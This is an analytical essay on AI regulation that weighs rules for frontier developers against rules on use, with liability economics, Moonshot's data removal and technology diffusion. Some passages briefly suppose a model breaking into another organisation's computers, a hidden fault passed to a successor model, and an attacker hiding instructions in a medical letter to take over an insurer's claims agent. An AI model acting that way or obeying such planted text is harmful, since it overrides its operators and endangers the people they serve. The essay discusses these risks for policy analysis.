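- An experiment gives the model internet access, and it breaks into another organisation's computers, as developers' own agents did in 2026.
- The company uses the model to trade on financial markets and disrupts them.
- The model has a hidden fault and passes it on to its successor, or misses an intruder it should have reported.

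Rules on use could cover the trading, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede. They could also cover the experiment if the law treats the developer as a deployer. The theft is harder to cover, because the thief will ignore any rule and a developer that guards its files badly has not misused the model. The inherited fault does involve a use, but no customer, sectoral regulator or decision about a member of the public. The Colorado and Texas measures would not apply to it, because they depend on a decision that affects someone's access to a service. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model would not help either, because it excludes research models that have not reached the market.

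A legislature could write a new rule for anyone who uses AI to build or guard other powerful AI. It would apply to almost nobody except the frontier companies, so in effect it would regulate frontier developers.

Testing before release does not solve the problem. Leicht points out in *AI Is Not A Product* that product regulation does not cover internal deployment. Even a test that works may come too late. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, observes in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that if a laboratory finds in testing that its model is dangerous and decides not to release it, someone can still steal the model or release it by accident. Its example is the LLaMA leak, which fits only partly because Meta had already sent the weights to outsiders.

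Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that companies blur the line between development and deployment by using models internally and trying them on hired testers before wide release. They added that a company may never intend to sell some of its models. They therefore considered a licence for development as well as one for release. To get a development licence, a company might have to show good security, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before a new training run. The United States already has such rules in other fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and undergo inspections and security checks.

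The argument shows that some rule has to apply inside the laboratory, but not how strict the rule should be. A developer already has reasons to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would bear only part of the loss if a thief used the model against a hospital. Enforcement is also harder inside a company. When the claims agent fails, a customer complains, but an internal failure may have no outside witness, so a regulator would rely on inspectors, whistleblowers and the company's own reports. CFG wants governments to decide in advance which systems nobody should develop. That would be even harder, because Anderljung and colleagues know of no rigorous way to predict what a planned model will be able to do.

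### A rule for the company

A rule that applies from March has to identify the companies it covers before there is a product. SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, think this kind of threshold was already failing. In September 2024, the month of the bill's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better with more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

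Counting the computation is difficult too. A legislature would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, the computation used to generate artificial training data, and any learning that continues after release. Two states could decide differently, so that one state's law covered a model and the other's did not. A law triggered by dangerous abilities instead of computation would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

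Their alternative is to regulate the company. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration.

The duties would apply to the company's activities. Model-based disclosure usually applies to each new model, but developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain models, and lawyers could argue for years about which results count as new models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. This would cover the successor model from March. The same law could address dangers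 that do not come from any single model, such as careless vetting of staff, or a skilled agent that knows no dangerous biology being combined with a weaker model that does.

They list possible duties beyond reporting without endorsing them. A company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or have independent auditors review its riskiest decisions. The strictest option is constant inspection, as at nuclear power stations. They call some kind of transparency duty prudent and take no position on the rest, partly because the two of them may disagree.

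They expect such a law to age better because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology, and because legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. This is a convincing argument for preferring a spending threshold to a computation threshold, but a fixed sum will still become outdated. As AI budgets grow, $1 billion will cover companies well behind the frontier, and legislators will have to raise it. Companies might also split up to stay under the limit, but this seems a smaller danger because courts and bank regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one.

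A more serious gap in a spending trigger is that a company copying the leaders may spend far less than $1 billion and still produce a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. They expect that society would then need huge investment in resilience, and that frontier companies would still need their own rules.

Supervising only a few companies also increases the danger of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. Three of the 2023 paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, where much of the expertise is. The paper acknowledges the danger and suggests consulting independent experts, rotating officials between posts and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry. To limit market concentration, the follow-up article proposes subsidising smaller developers and using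 antitrust law.

The $1 billion trigger spares start-ups the cost of compliance, but officials who meet the same ten companies every month may still adopt those companies' outlook. Ball and Ramakrishnan take banking as their model, yet supervisors were watching the large banks before 2008 and failed to prevent the crisis. Insurance regulators can be captured too, so this risk is a weak reason to leave developers unregulated. Publishing what developers report and paying for independent staff would help guard against it.

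### Asking once or asking thousands of times

Rules on developers might also make regulation cheaper overall. Ritchie, who co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, makes this argument about Britain, where sectoral regulators oversee AI at the point of use. If several of them want AI products to resist jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards), they can ask a few frontier companies once, or ask intermediaries thousands of times, though the intermediaries have neither the expertise nor the means to comply. A single regulator for models would also reduce the number of overlapping rules. Ritchie compares this to car regulation, which requires manufacturers to fit seatbelts and motorists to drive carefully.

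Use-based rules can impose costs on a wide range of businesses. Under the Texas bill HB 1709, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

Ritchie gives no figures for the saving, which depends on the banking and health regulators. Thousands of firms save money if those regulators accept the developer's test results and drop their own demands, but the new rule is an additional cost if the demands stay. Some duties cannot move to the developer in any case. For example, the maker of the claims agent would still have to check how it reads surgeons' abbreviations.

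Ritchie's proposal is modest. It would make binding the voluntary principles that most frontier companies accepted in Seoul, which include testing before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies dangerous abilities and advises the government, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model or fix one. Companies might share less with AISI if a regulator could use the information against them, so Ritchie would keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit what passes between them. Cooperation may weaken even without a regulator, because a company that AISI has told about a new danger may be liable for negligence if it does nothing.

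Most of the companies are American or Chinese, which limits what a British rule can achieve. Ritchie concedes that banning a model in Britain would not keep out a virus that someone abroad made with it. A ban could still keep an unsafe chatbot away from British children.

### What Moonshot's data removal achieved

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried the measure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested, removing dangerous material from training. Its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at attacking software during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks on which it rewarded the model. It removed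 both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, while K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin.

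The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. That makes little difference to an attacker who can choose among many targets. Much of the remaining improvement probably came from general coding ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

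The result supports frontier rules in one respect, since only the developer could have trained the model both ways and measured the difference. It also strengthens Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against triggers based mainly on a model's initial training. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July 2026 British and American government testers gave K3 an overall score of 32.2% in cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. The official notice, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), includes a test of whether the model can turn a known flaw into a complete attack. Three months later, further training on the same base had more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's own exploit test, even with the security material removed.

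Critics of such removals object that the knowledge also has good uses. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Leicht argues more broadly that the general knowledge and skill at explaining that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to a criminal. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can partly answer this objection by giving the full ability to people it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Moonshot had to choose one level of ability for everyone who might download the weights.

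Another reply is to count only the danger that a model adds. Anderljung and colleagues would treat an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what it would be without the model. Moonshot has a similar policy. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been on sale for at least three months. But the developers of those closed models provide safeguards and can cut off abusive customers, so weights that anyone can run privately may add more danger than the comparison suggests. The level of ability that Moonshot's policy permits also rises whenever a closed developer releases something stronger. A rule that held back the most dangerous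 closed models would therefore hold back Moonshot's open ones too, as long as Moonshot kept to its policy.

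## The case for dividing duties between developers and users

People who want to divide duties agree with one side that an insurer knows its own claims department better than any developer could, and with the other that only the developer can fix a fault in the model for every customer at once. They see the open question as which duties each party should carry.

Ritchie and colleagues dispute the argument that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They reply that most fields regulate both, and they add electricity, which people often compare to AI, to the examples of medicines and aviation. Power stations, house wiring and toasters each have their own safety rules, and the rules for toasters do not make the others unnecessary. Ritchie and colleagues also expect most of AI's economic benefit to come from its use, so they think prudent rules for developers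 need not reduce growth much. That is plausible for testing and disclosure rules, but a rule that delayed releases by a year would also hurt users, who would have to wait for the product.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) also want more than one kind of rule. They accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but call them incomplete, because AI products build on older problems of market concentration and data collection that Congress never dealt with.

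To decide how much to demand at each stage, a legislature can draw on half a century of work on the economics of accidents.

### Who can prevent a harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. His reasoning is more about incentives than blame. A firm that bears a €10,000 loss it could have prevented for €3,000 will spend the €3,000 next time. If the loss falls instead on a firm that would need €15,000 to prevent it, that firm will pay for the damage and let the accident happen again.

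Courts rarely know these costs. Under a well-known American test for negligence, the judge compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted courts to ask the easier question of which party was in the better position to make that comparison and act on it. The court would make that party bear the loss and leave the comparison to it.

For the claims agent, the party best placed to act depends on the fault. The insurer can best judge how many refusals its clerks should review, and the integrator can best judge how many years of records the connector should fetch. If the model misreads surgeons' abbreviations because of its training, the developer is best placed to act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in knowledge and notes that integrators are often smaller and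 less skilled than the developer, yet adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs.

A regulated firm may be unaware of a risk because its supplier keeps it confidential or has not noticed it either. Reed and colleagues add that some risks arise only when components from different companies work together. Suppose the connector delivers the newest records first and the model gives most weight to what it reads first. The model then gives little weight to an old injury that justifies the operation, and neither company would find the problem by testing its own component.

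This uncertainty weakens Calabresi's rule. *Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, examines accidents that either of two parties could prevent. If neither can observe the other's costs, neither can tell who could prevent the accident more cheaply, so they cannot predict whom a court will hold responsible. The party with the lower costs may then fail to take precautions. A statute that sets out each party's duties in advance removes some of the guesswork, provided the legislature assigns them sensibly.

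### Lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand

Each duty can be set as a safety rule or as liability for harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that bear on the choice: whether authorities or firms know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

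Firms usually know more than officials about their own work, which is an argument for liability. A developer knows its model better than a government does, though a government with secret intelligence may know more about pathogens or foreign hackers. An insurer knows its claims department but sees only its own mistakes. It could mistake four wrongly refused claims in a year for bad luck, while a regulator that sees two thousand across the market can recognise a pattern. The integrator could recognise it too, if its contracts let it collect the results.

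Frontier developers and large insurers can pay for most ordinary harm, but many integrators are start-ups that one large judgment would bankrupt. Integrators are also hard to sue, because the customer sees the insurer's name on the refusal letter and may never learn who built the agent, let alone who trained the model. Some harm never leads to a lawsuit. If the agent refuses slightly too many claims from people with one rare illness, each of them may assume the refusal was sound.

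Lawsuits cost money only when something goes wrong, while inspectors draw salaries every year. Governments can afford to inspect ten developers, but not thousands of deployers unless a sectoral regulator already visits them.

Liability therefore regulates the insurer fairly well but the integrator badly. Lawsuits do little to deter a start-up that has few assets and is unknown to the people it might harm. Rules that apply beforehand, such as compulsory testing, logs or insurance, would suit it better, although there are too many integrators to inspect closely. Liability would work only partly on the developer, which can pay for wrongful refusals but not for a catastrophe, and victims would have trouble tracing either to the model.

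Governments can also combine the two methods. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when they should. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if one occurs. Society wants the lowest total of *x + p(x)h*. But a firm that has assets *y*, and faces a lawsuit with probability *q*, will minimise

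*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

A firm decides how much care to take as though the harm it could cause were only *q* times the smaller of that harm and its own assets, where *q* is the probability that it is sued. An integrator with €3m in assets and an even chance of escaping suit therefore takes only as much care to prevent a €50m loss as it would to prevent a €1.5m loss.

Regulation has a different defect in this model. The regulator cannot tell one firm's risk from another's, so it sets a single standard to suit the average, which is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones. Combining regulation with liability usually works better than using either alone. A modest standard makes every firm take some care, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the more dangerous firms a reason to do more. The standard can therefore be lower than it would have to be without liability. Liability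 adds nothing, however, when *q* or *y* is so small that no firm would do more than the standard requires.

### Five hundred insurers and one developer

Shavell's model has no supply chain, so an invented example is needed to show what happens when two companies' precautions overlap. Suppose that 500 insurers use the claims agent and that each wrongly refuses four claims a year, costing the customer €10,000 each time. The total harm is €20m a year. The developer can spend €2m a year training the model to read medical records better, which would prevent 30% of the errors. An insurer can spend €10,000 a year having clerks check its refusals, which would prevent 80% of its own errors.

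Preventing an error costs the developer about €3,300 and an insurer about €3,100, so the insurers are the cheapest cost avoiders by a narrow margin. If all of them run the checks, they spend €5m and avert €16m of harm, leaving €4m. The developer's fix would avert 30% of that remainder, or €1.2m, which is less than the fix costs, so a law that required both precautions would waste €0.8m a year.

Now suppose only 40% of the insurers comply. Their checks cost €2m and avert €6.4m of harm, leaving €13.6m. The fix averts a further €4.08m, about twice what it costs. The table below shows amounts in millions of euros a year. The total cost is the remaining harm plus all spending on prevention.

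| Insurers that check | Harm left after checks | Harm the fix would then avert | Total cost without fix | Total cost with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.0 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 2.16 | 11.2 | 11.04 |
| 40% | 13.6 | 4.08 | 15.6 | 13.52 |
| None | 20.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |

The fix is worth making unless more than five in six insurers comply. The best division of duties therefore depends on how well users carry out theirs, which legislators can only guess when they write the law.

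There is good reason to expect poor compliance, because the customers suffer the harm and a wrongful refusal may even save the insurer the price of the operation. Ignoring that saving, the check costs each insurer €10,000 and prevents €32,000 of harm, so the insurer saves money by skipping it unless customers would otherwise recover at least 31% of their losses through successful complaints.

Better enforcement might be better value than the developer's fix. Full compliance without the fix costs €9m, against €13.52m for 40% compliance with it. A regulator who could bring the other 300 insurers into compliance for less than €4.5m a year, or about €15,000 each, should do that first. This may be realistic for an insurance regulator that already inspects insurers. Small clinics and school districts have no such inspector, so the developer's fix may be the only precaution that reaches all of them.

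Several assumptions in the example favour the insurers. If the improvement lasted two years without further spending, it would pay for itself even under full compliance. A model that reads medical records better would also help hospitals and every other customer with similar files. The result also depends on which errors the fix removes. The example assumes that it removes the same share of errors whether or not a clerk would have caught them. With every insurer checking, the fix would avert €4m if it removed all the errors that clerks miss, and nothing if it removed only errors that clerks catch.

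The integrator might do better than either of the others by building the agent so that no refusal goes out until a clerk approves it. An insurer would then have to remove a safeguard instead of neglecting to add one. The clerks would still cost money, though, and Reed and colleagues warn that people in this position may come to approve whatever the software recommends.

In principle, the insurers could also pay the developer €4,000 each to make the fix. But every insurer would benefit whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar market, in which one developer sells access to several competing firms that bear the cost of accidents. Each firm bargains over its fee, and the fees give the developer some reward for a safer model. But the fees may not reflect the full benefit of the added safety, so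 the developer may invest too little in it.

### When the loss is larger than the firm

Wrongful refusals are small, frequent harms, and they fall in proportion to the number of insurers that check. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that an attacker hides instructions in a medical letter, takes control of one insurer's agent, and uses it to do €10bn of damage across the payments system. The expected harm from such an attack is €10m a year, half that from wrongful refusals.

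Spread over 500 insurers, that comes to €20,000 each, so a €10,000 safeguard that stopped the attack would be worth buying. But an insurer with assets of €200m cannot lose more than €200m. By Shavell's formula, the danger costs it only €400 a year, even if it is certain to be sued, so it will not buy the safeguard. Raising the damages would change nothing, because the insurer could not pay them.

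An attacker can look for the one careless insurer, so protecting most of them helps little. If each of the 500 insurers independently has a 99% chance of keeping its safeguard in order, the chance that all of them do is below 1%. These facts shift the duty towards the developer, which can build a safeguard into the model that all 500 use.

A developer with €50bn would bear the whole €10bn if it lost in court, so it would pay €2m a year to prevent the attack, provided someone could prove the model was at fault. If a suit has only a one in ten chance of success, the developer's expected liability falls to €1m a year, which is less than the cost of prevention, and it saves money by doing nothing. If the harm were €1 trillion, even the developer could pay only a twentieth of it. A safety rule that applies before any harm occurs does not depend on proving fault or on the developer's ability to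 pay, so catastrophic risk is the strongest ground for regulating developers.

The insurers would still need limits on how much money an agent can move without a signature, because the developer's safeguard may fail and does not stop an attacker who uses another company's model.

### The months before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who ran the 2023 workshops on frontier rules with Fist, makes a proposal for capabilities that will spread whatever any one developer does. She observes that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while reaching any given level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. She argues that governments can keep track of whoever is at the frontier, but cannot for long keep a fixed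 ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it. Export controls on chips, for example, might reduce the number of players able to build the largest clusters, but could not stop someone from running a few chips in a basement.

She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that even real nuclear controls took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls could work only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

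Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare, because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. To prepare for hacking, they could teach power companies and hospitals what to expect, help them change their security practices, and build the newest models into defensive software. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, expand disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as sketches.

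Bernardi and colleagues define the broader idea, societal adaptation, as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. A hospital facing AI-assisted hackers, for example, would adapt by repairing old software before an attack and keeping backups that let the wards reopen afterwards. They also point out that the alternative, limiting development and access, blocks useful work as well as harmful work.

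The proposal assigns duties in sequence. The developer has to test for dangerous abilities and report them early, because it sees them first. The state has to pass on the warning and pay for defences that no single firm would buy. Hospitals, banks and power companies then have to install them. A rule for frontier developers provides the warning, but the warning is useless unless others act on it.

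Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is a limited delay, such as keeping a new model private for a time before anyone publishes an open equivalent. The other is better forecasting, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps a novice with the steps towards a biological weapon. The lags between closed and open models in 2026, mostly between three and ten months, make forecasting more urgent. If a hospital needs a year to replace vulnerable equipment and the lag is five months, it needs the warning seven months before the first capable model appears. Developers cannot reliably predict models' abilities that far ahead, so some warnings will be false. Backups and disease monitoring would still be worth the money, because they also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics.

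Toner acknowledges that adaptation may not be enough. A new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive together. She also limits the argument to misuse. She is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but almost none with machines more capable than they are.

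### Whether each party can blame the others

Critics object that dividing a duty among three companies may leave none of them bound by it. After the refused operation, the developer can blame the agent's instructions, the integrator can blame the overworked clerk, and the insurer can say that it bought the product in good faith. Reed and colleagues call this fragmented accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that blame tends to fall wrongly on the supervisor who approves the last step rather than on the designer of the component that caused the error. It also warns that any party that doesn't stand to bear the loss will invest too little in preventing it.

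The companies may also rely on one another before anything goes wrong. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's product. Both invest in safety and share the revenue. In the paper's simplest example, safety reaches 0.5 without any law. If a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, and the two firms split revenue equally, the model's equations imply that the developer cuts its contribution from 0.25 to zero, because the specialist has to make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, and the specialist keeps almost no profit.

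Two minimum safety levels, 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, remove the problem. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each had wanted the other to invest more in safety, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so.

This result rests on the assumption that safer products bring in more revenue. That assumption fits a chatbot whose mistakes embarrass the company using it better than it fits an insurer's agent whose wrongful refusals save the insurer money. In Tsoy's model, which has several competing firms and different costs, regulation does not backfire, and a minimum standard on either the developer or the firms raises investment in safety. Neither model uses data from real companies, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Both still show how a developer may invest too little in safety when all the formal duties fall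 on the firms downstream.

Blame can also be assigned to the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that a machine cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again among the victim, the person using the system and the company that deployed it. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. The range is wide, and the participants were online volunteers who did not deliberate as a jury. However, any fault that moves to the victim usually reduces the victim's compensation.

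Defenders of divided duties reply that the law should give each company its own duty, which an investigator can check without first settling who caused the harm. The developer would disclose known failings, the integrator would test the agent on old claims and keep logs, and the insurer would review refusals, all as legal requirements. An insurer that skipped the reviews could not use the developer's poor disclosure as an excuse. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the regulated firm, here the insurer, and add duties for the others according to what each contributes, knows and can control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the same principle to contracts, so that a developer could not escape responsibility for the model by naming the customer as the system's owner.

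Dividing duties between developers and users does not by itself ensure that a victim is compensated. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a jury assigns 1% of the fault to the victim, 1% to a rich developer and 98% to a start-up that has since gone bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim collects $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the developer, which may then try to recover the start-up's share. Nguyen and colleagues favour a narrow version of joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) draws on American toxic-waste cleanup law, under which a company that contributed to the damage is liable unless it can show otherwise. A similar rule for AI would make the companies that hold the records responsible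 for tracing the fault.

A developer that might have to pay for a customer's mistakes has reason to vet its customers and require them to carry insurance, which would be useful, but it might also stop selling to start-ups. Colorado's 2026 law divides liability in discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, which is fairer to a company that did little wrong. But if the other company is bankrupt, the person harmed could be left to bear its share of the loss.

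## How quickly general-purpose technologies spread

Colorado passed its first broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026. Insurers have until January 2027 to prepare for the replacement. That pace of lawmaking may be tolerable if insurers adopt AI slowly, but it is risky if they adopt it quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A change that gradual would give sectoral regulators time to learn from early failures.

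### Four processes with different speeds

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. In the insurance example, a laboratory invents a way to train models that can read medical records, a software firm innovates by building the claims agent, and the Colorado insurer adopts it. The technology then diffuses as other insurers retrain clerks, rewrite procedures and deal with their own regulators.

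Narayanan and Kapoor think AI methods can improve suddenly, but products for risky work improve only as fast as their makers can safely test them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because their makers could expand each round of driving only as far as was safe. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so makers may have to train a product for the same job again at each firm.

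Some of their best evidence concerns software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit another crime. They helped compile a list of about 50 such applications and found that most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Safety was a major reason for the delay in adopting newer methods, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce this caution. This is a problem for anyone who cites slow adoption as a reason to postpone rules on use, because if AI spreads slowly through medicine when the law requires evidence first, existing rules on use are partly causing the slow adoption.

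### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The main historical example comes from Paul David, an economic historian who compared computers with electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David thought the history of electricity could explain why. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) starts in 1881, when Edison introduced central stations that generated power for electric lighting. Electric motors accounted for well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904.

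Electricity's share of the power driving machinery in US factories reached one half only around 1920, about forty years after the first central power station opened. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the share then rose to nearly 80% by 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to the labour and capital used, had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

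Much of the delay came from the design of existing factories. In a steam-powered plant, heavy overhead shafts and belts carried power from a central engine to the machines. Many owners first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive, and left the rest of the factory as it was. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, let owners put up lighter, single-storey buildings, place machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, also concludes that the extra output from labour and capital mattered more than the energy saved. But it rarely paid to replace a steam-age factory that still worked, so many owners waited until the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment in new plants.

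Electricity also had to become cheap. Its real price fell substantially after about 1914, as large regional utilities replaced generators in individual factories. Political changes helped by letting the utilities largely escape regulation by town governments. Wages rose sharply when mass immigration from Europe ended. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the new factories and the new labour market together.

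David warned against using this history to predict how quickly later technologies will spread. By one measure, electric drive took 25 years to grow from 0.5% to 38% of factory power, while computers took about 18 years to make the same gain as a share of business equipment. Even where the figures for the two technologies matched more closely, he thought the match was probably a coincidence, because how a technology spreads depends on private and public decisions that nobody has yet made.

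The forty years are also a poor guide for a safety regulator because they measure how long electricity took to make factories more productive, and a badly wired building could catch fire as soon as it had power.

### Adoption lags in 166 countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

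Comin and Hobijn inferred adoption dates from annual figures such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of cars in each country. In their model, these figures, adjusted for the size and income of the economy, rise steeply just after adoption and more gently later. If growth is slowing faster in one country than in another, the first country probably adopted the technology more recently. The 2008 version of their paper uses the example of steam and motor ships, whose invention it dates to an American patent of 1788. The curves imply that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

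The method gave usable estimates for about two thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. In 394 cases it put adoption more than ten years before the technology existed. Comin and Hobijn also took part of the curve's shape from American data and assumed it was the same everywhere, which worked badly for telegraphs and passenger railways. The average is therefore rough, and individual cases vary widely around it.

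Newer technologies spread much faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented, and this trend began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot continue forever. At that rate, a 15-year lag would fall to zero for a technology invented 35 years later.

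AI may already spread with almost no delay, since a developer can offer a new model in most countries on the same day. But early arrival does not guarantee heavy use. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, finds an average adoption lag of 41 years across 31 technologies, and estimates that developing economies use technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones.

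In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that using a technology widely matters more to a country's power than being first to invent it. In Ding's account of past industrial revolutions, the countries that rose were those whose institutions adapted so that the whole economy could use a general-purpose technology. A rival account credits the countries that made the great discoveries and dominated the new industries.

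If Ding is right, a rule that discourages thousands of hospitals and insurers from using AI may harm a country more than one that briefly delays a frontier model. This is an argument against burdensome rules on adoption, but not against all rules on adoption. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that regulation can encourage diffusion as well as inhibit it. For example, a hospital may be more willing to buy a diagnostic tool if a regulator has checked it.

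### The S-shaped curve

Researchers often describe diffusion with an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. Let *K* be the share of people or firms that will eventually adopt, *t₀* the date when half of those have done so, and *r* the growth rate. The share that has adopted by time *t* is

*A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))*.

Adoption grows almost exponentially at first, gains the most users per year at the midpoint, and slows as it approaches the ceiling *K*. It takes 2 ln 9 / *r*, or about 4.4/*r*, to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

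Electric drive rose from 5% in 1899 to about half in 1919, which implies a logistic growth rate of roughly 0.15 a year if the ceiling is 100%. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes 29 years.

The polling company Gallup provides comparable figures for AI. *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (North State Journal, 2026) reports that 21% of US workers used AI at least occasionally in 2023. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year by the third quarter of 2026. These figures imply a growth rate of about 0.45, which would take adoption from 10% to 90% in only ten years.

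Growth may have slowed since. Gallup found in February 2026 that half of US employees used AI at work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The gain of three points in about six months is roughly half what the curve predicts near its midpoint. The shortfall could be survey noise or a sign that adoption will level off well below 100%.

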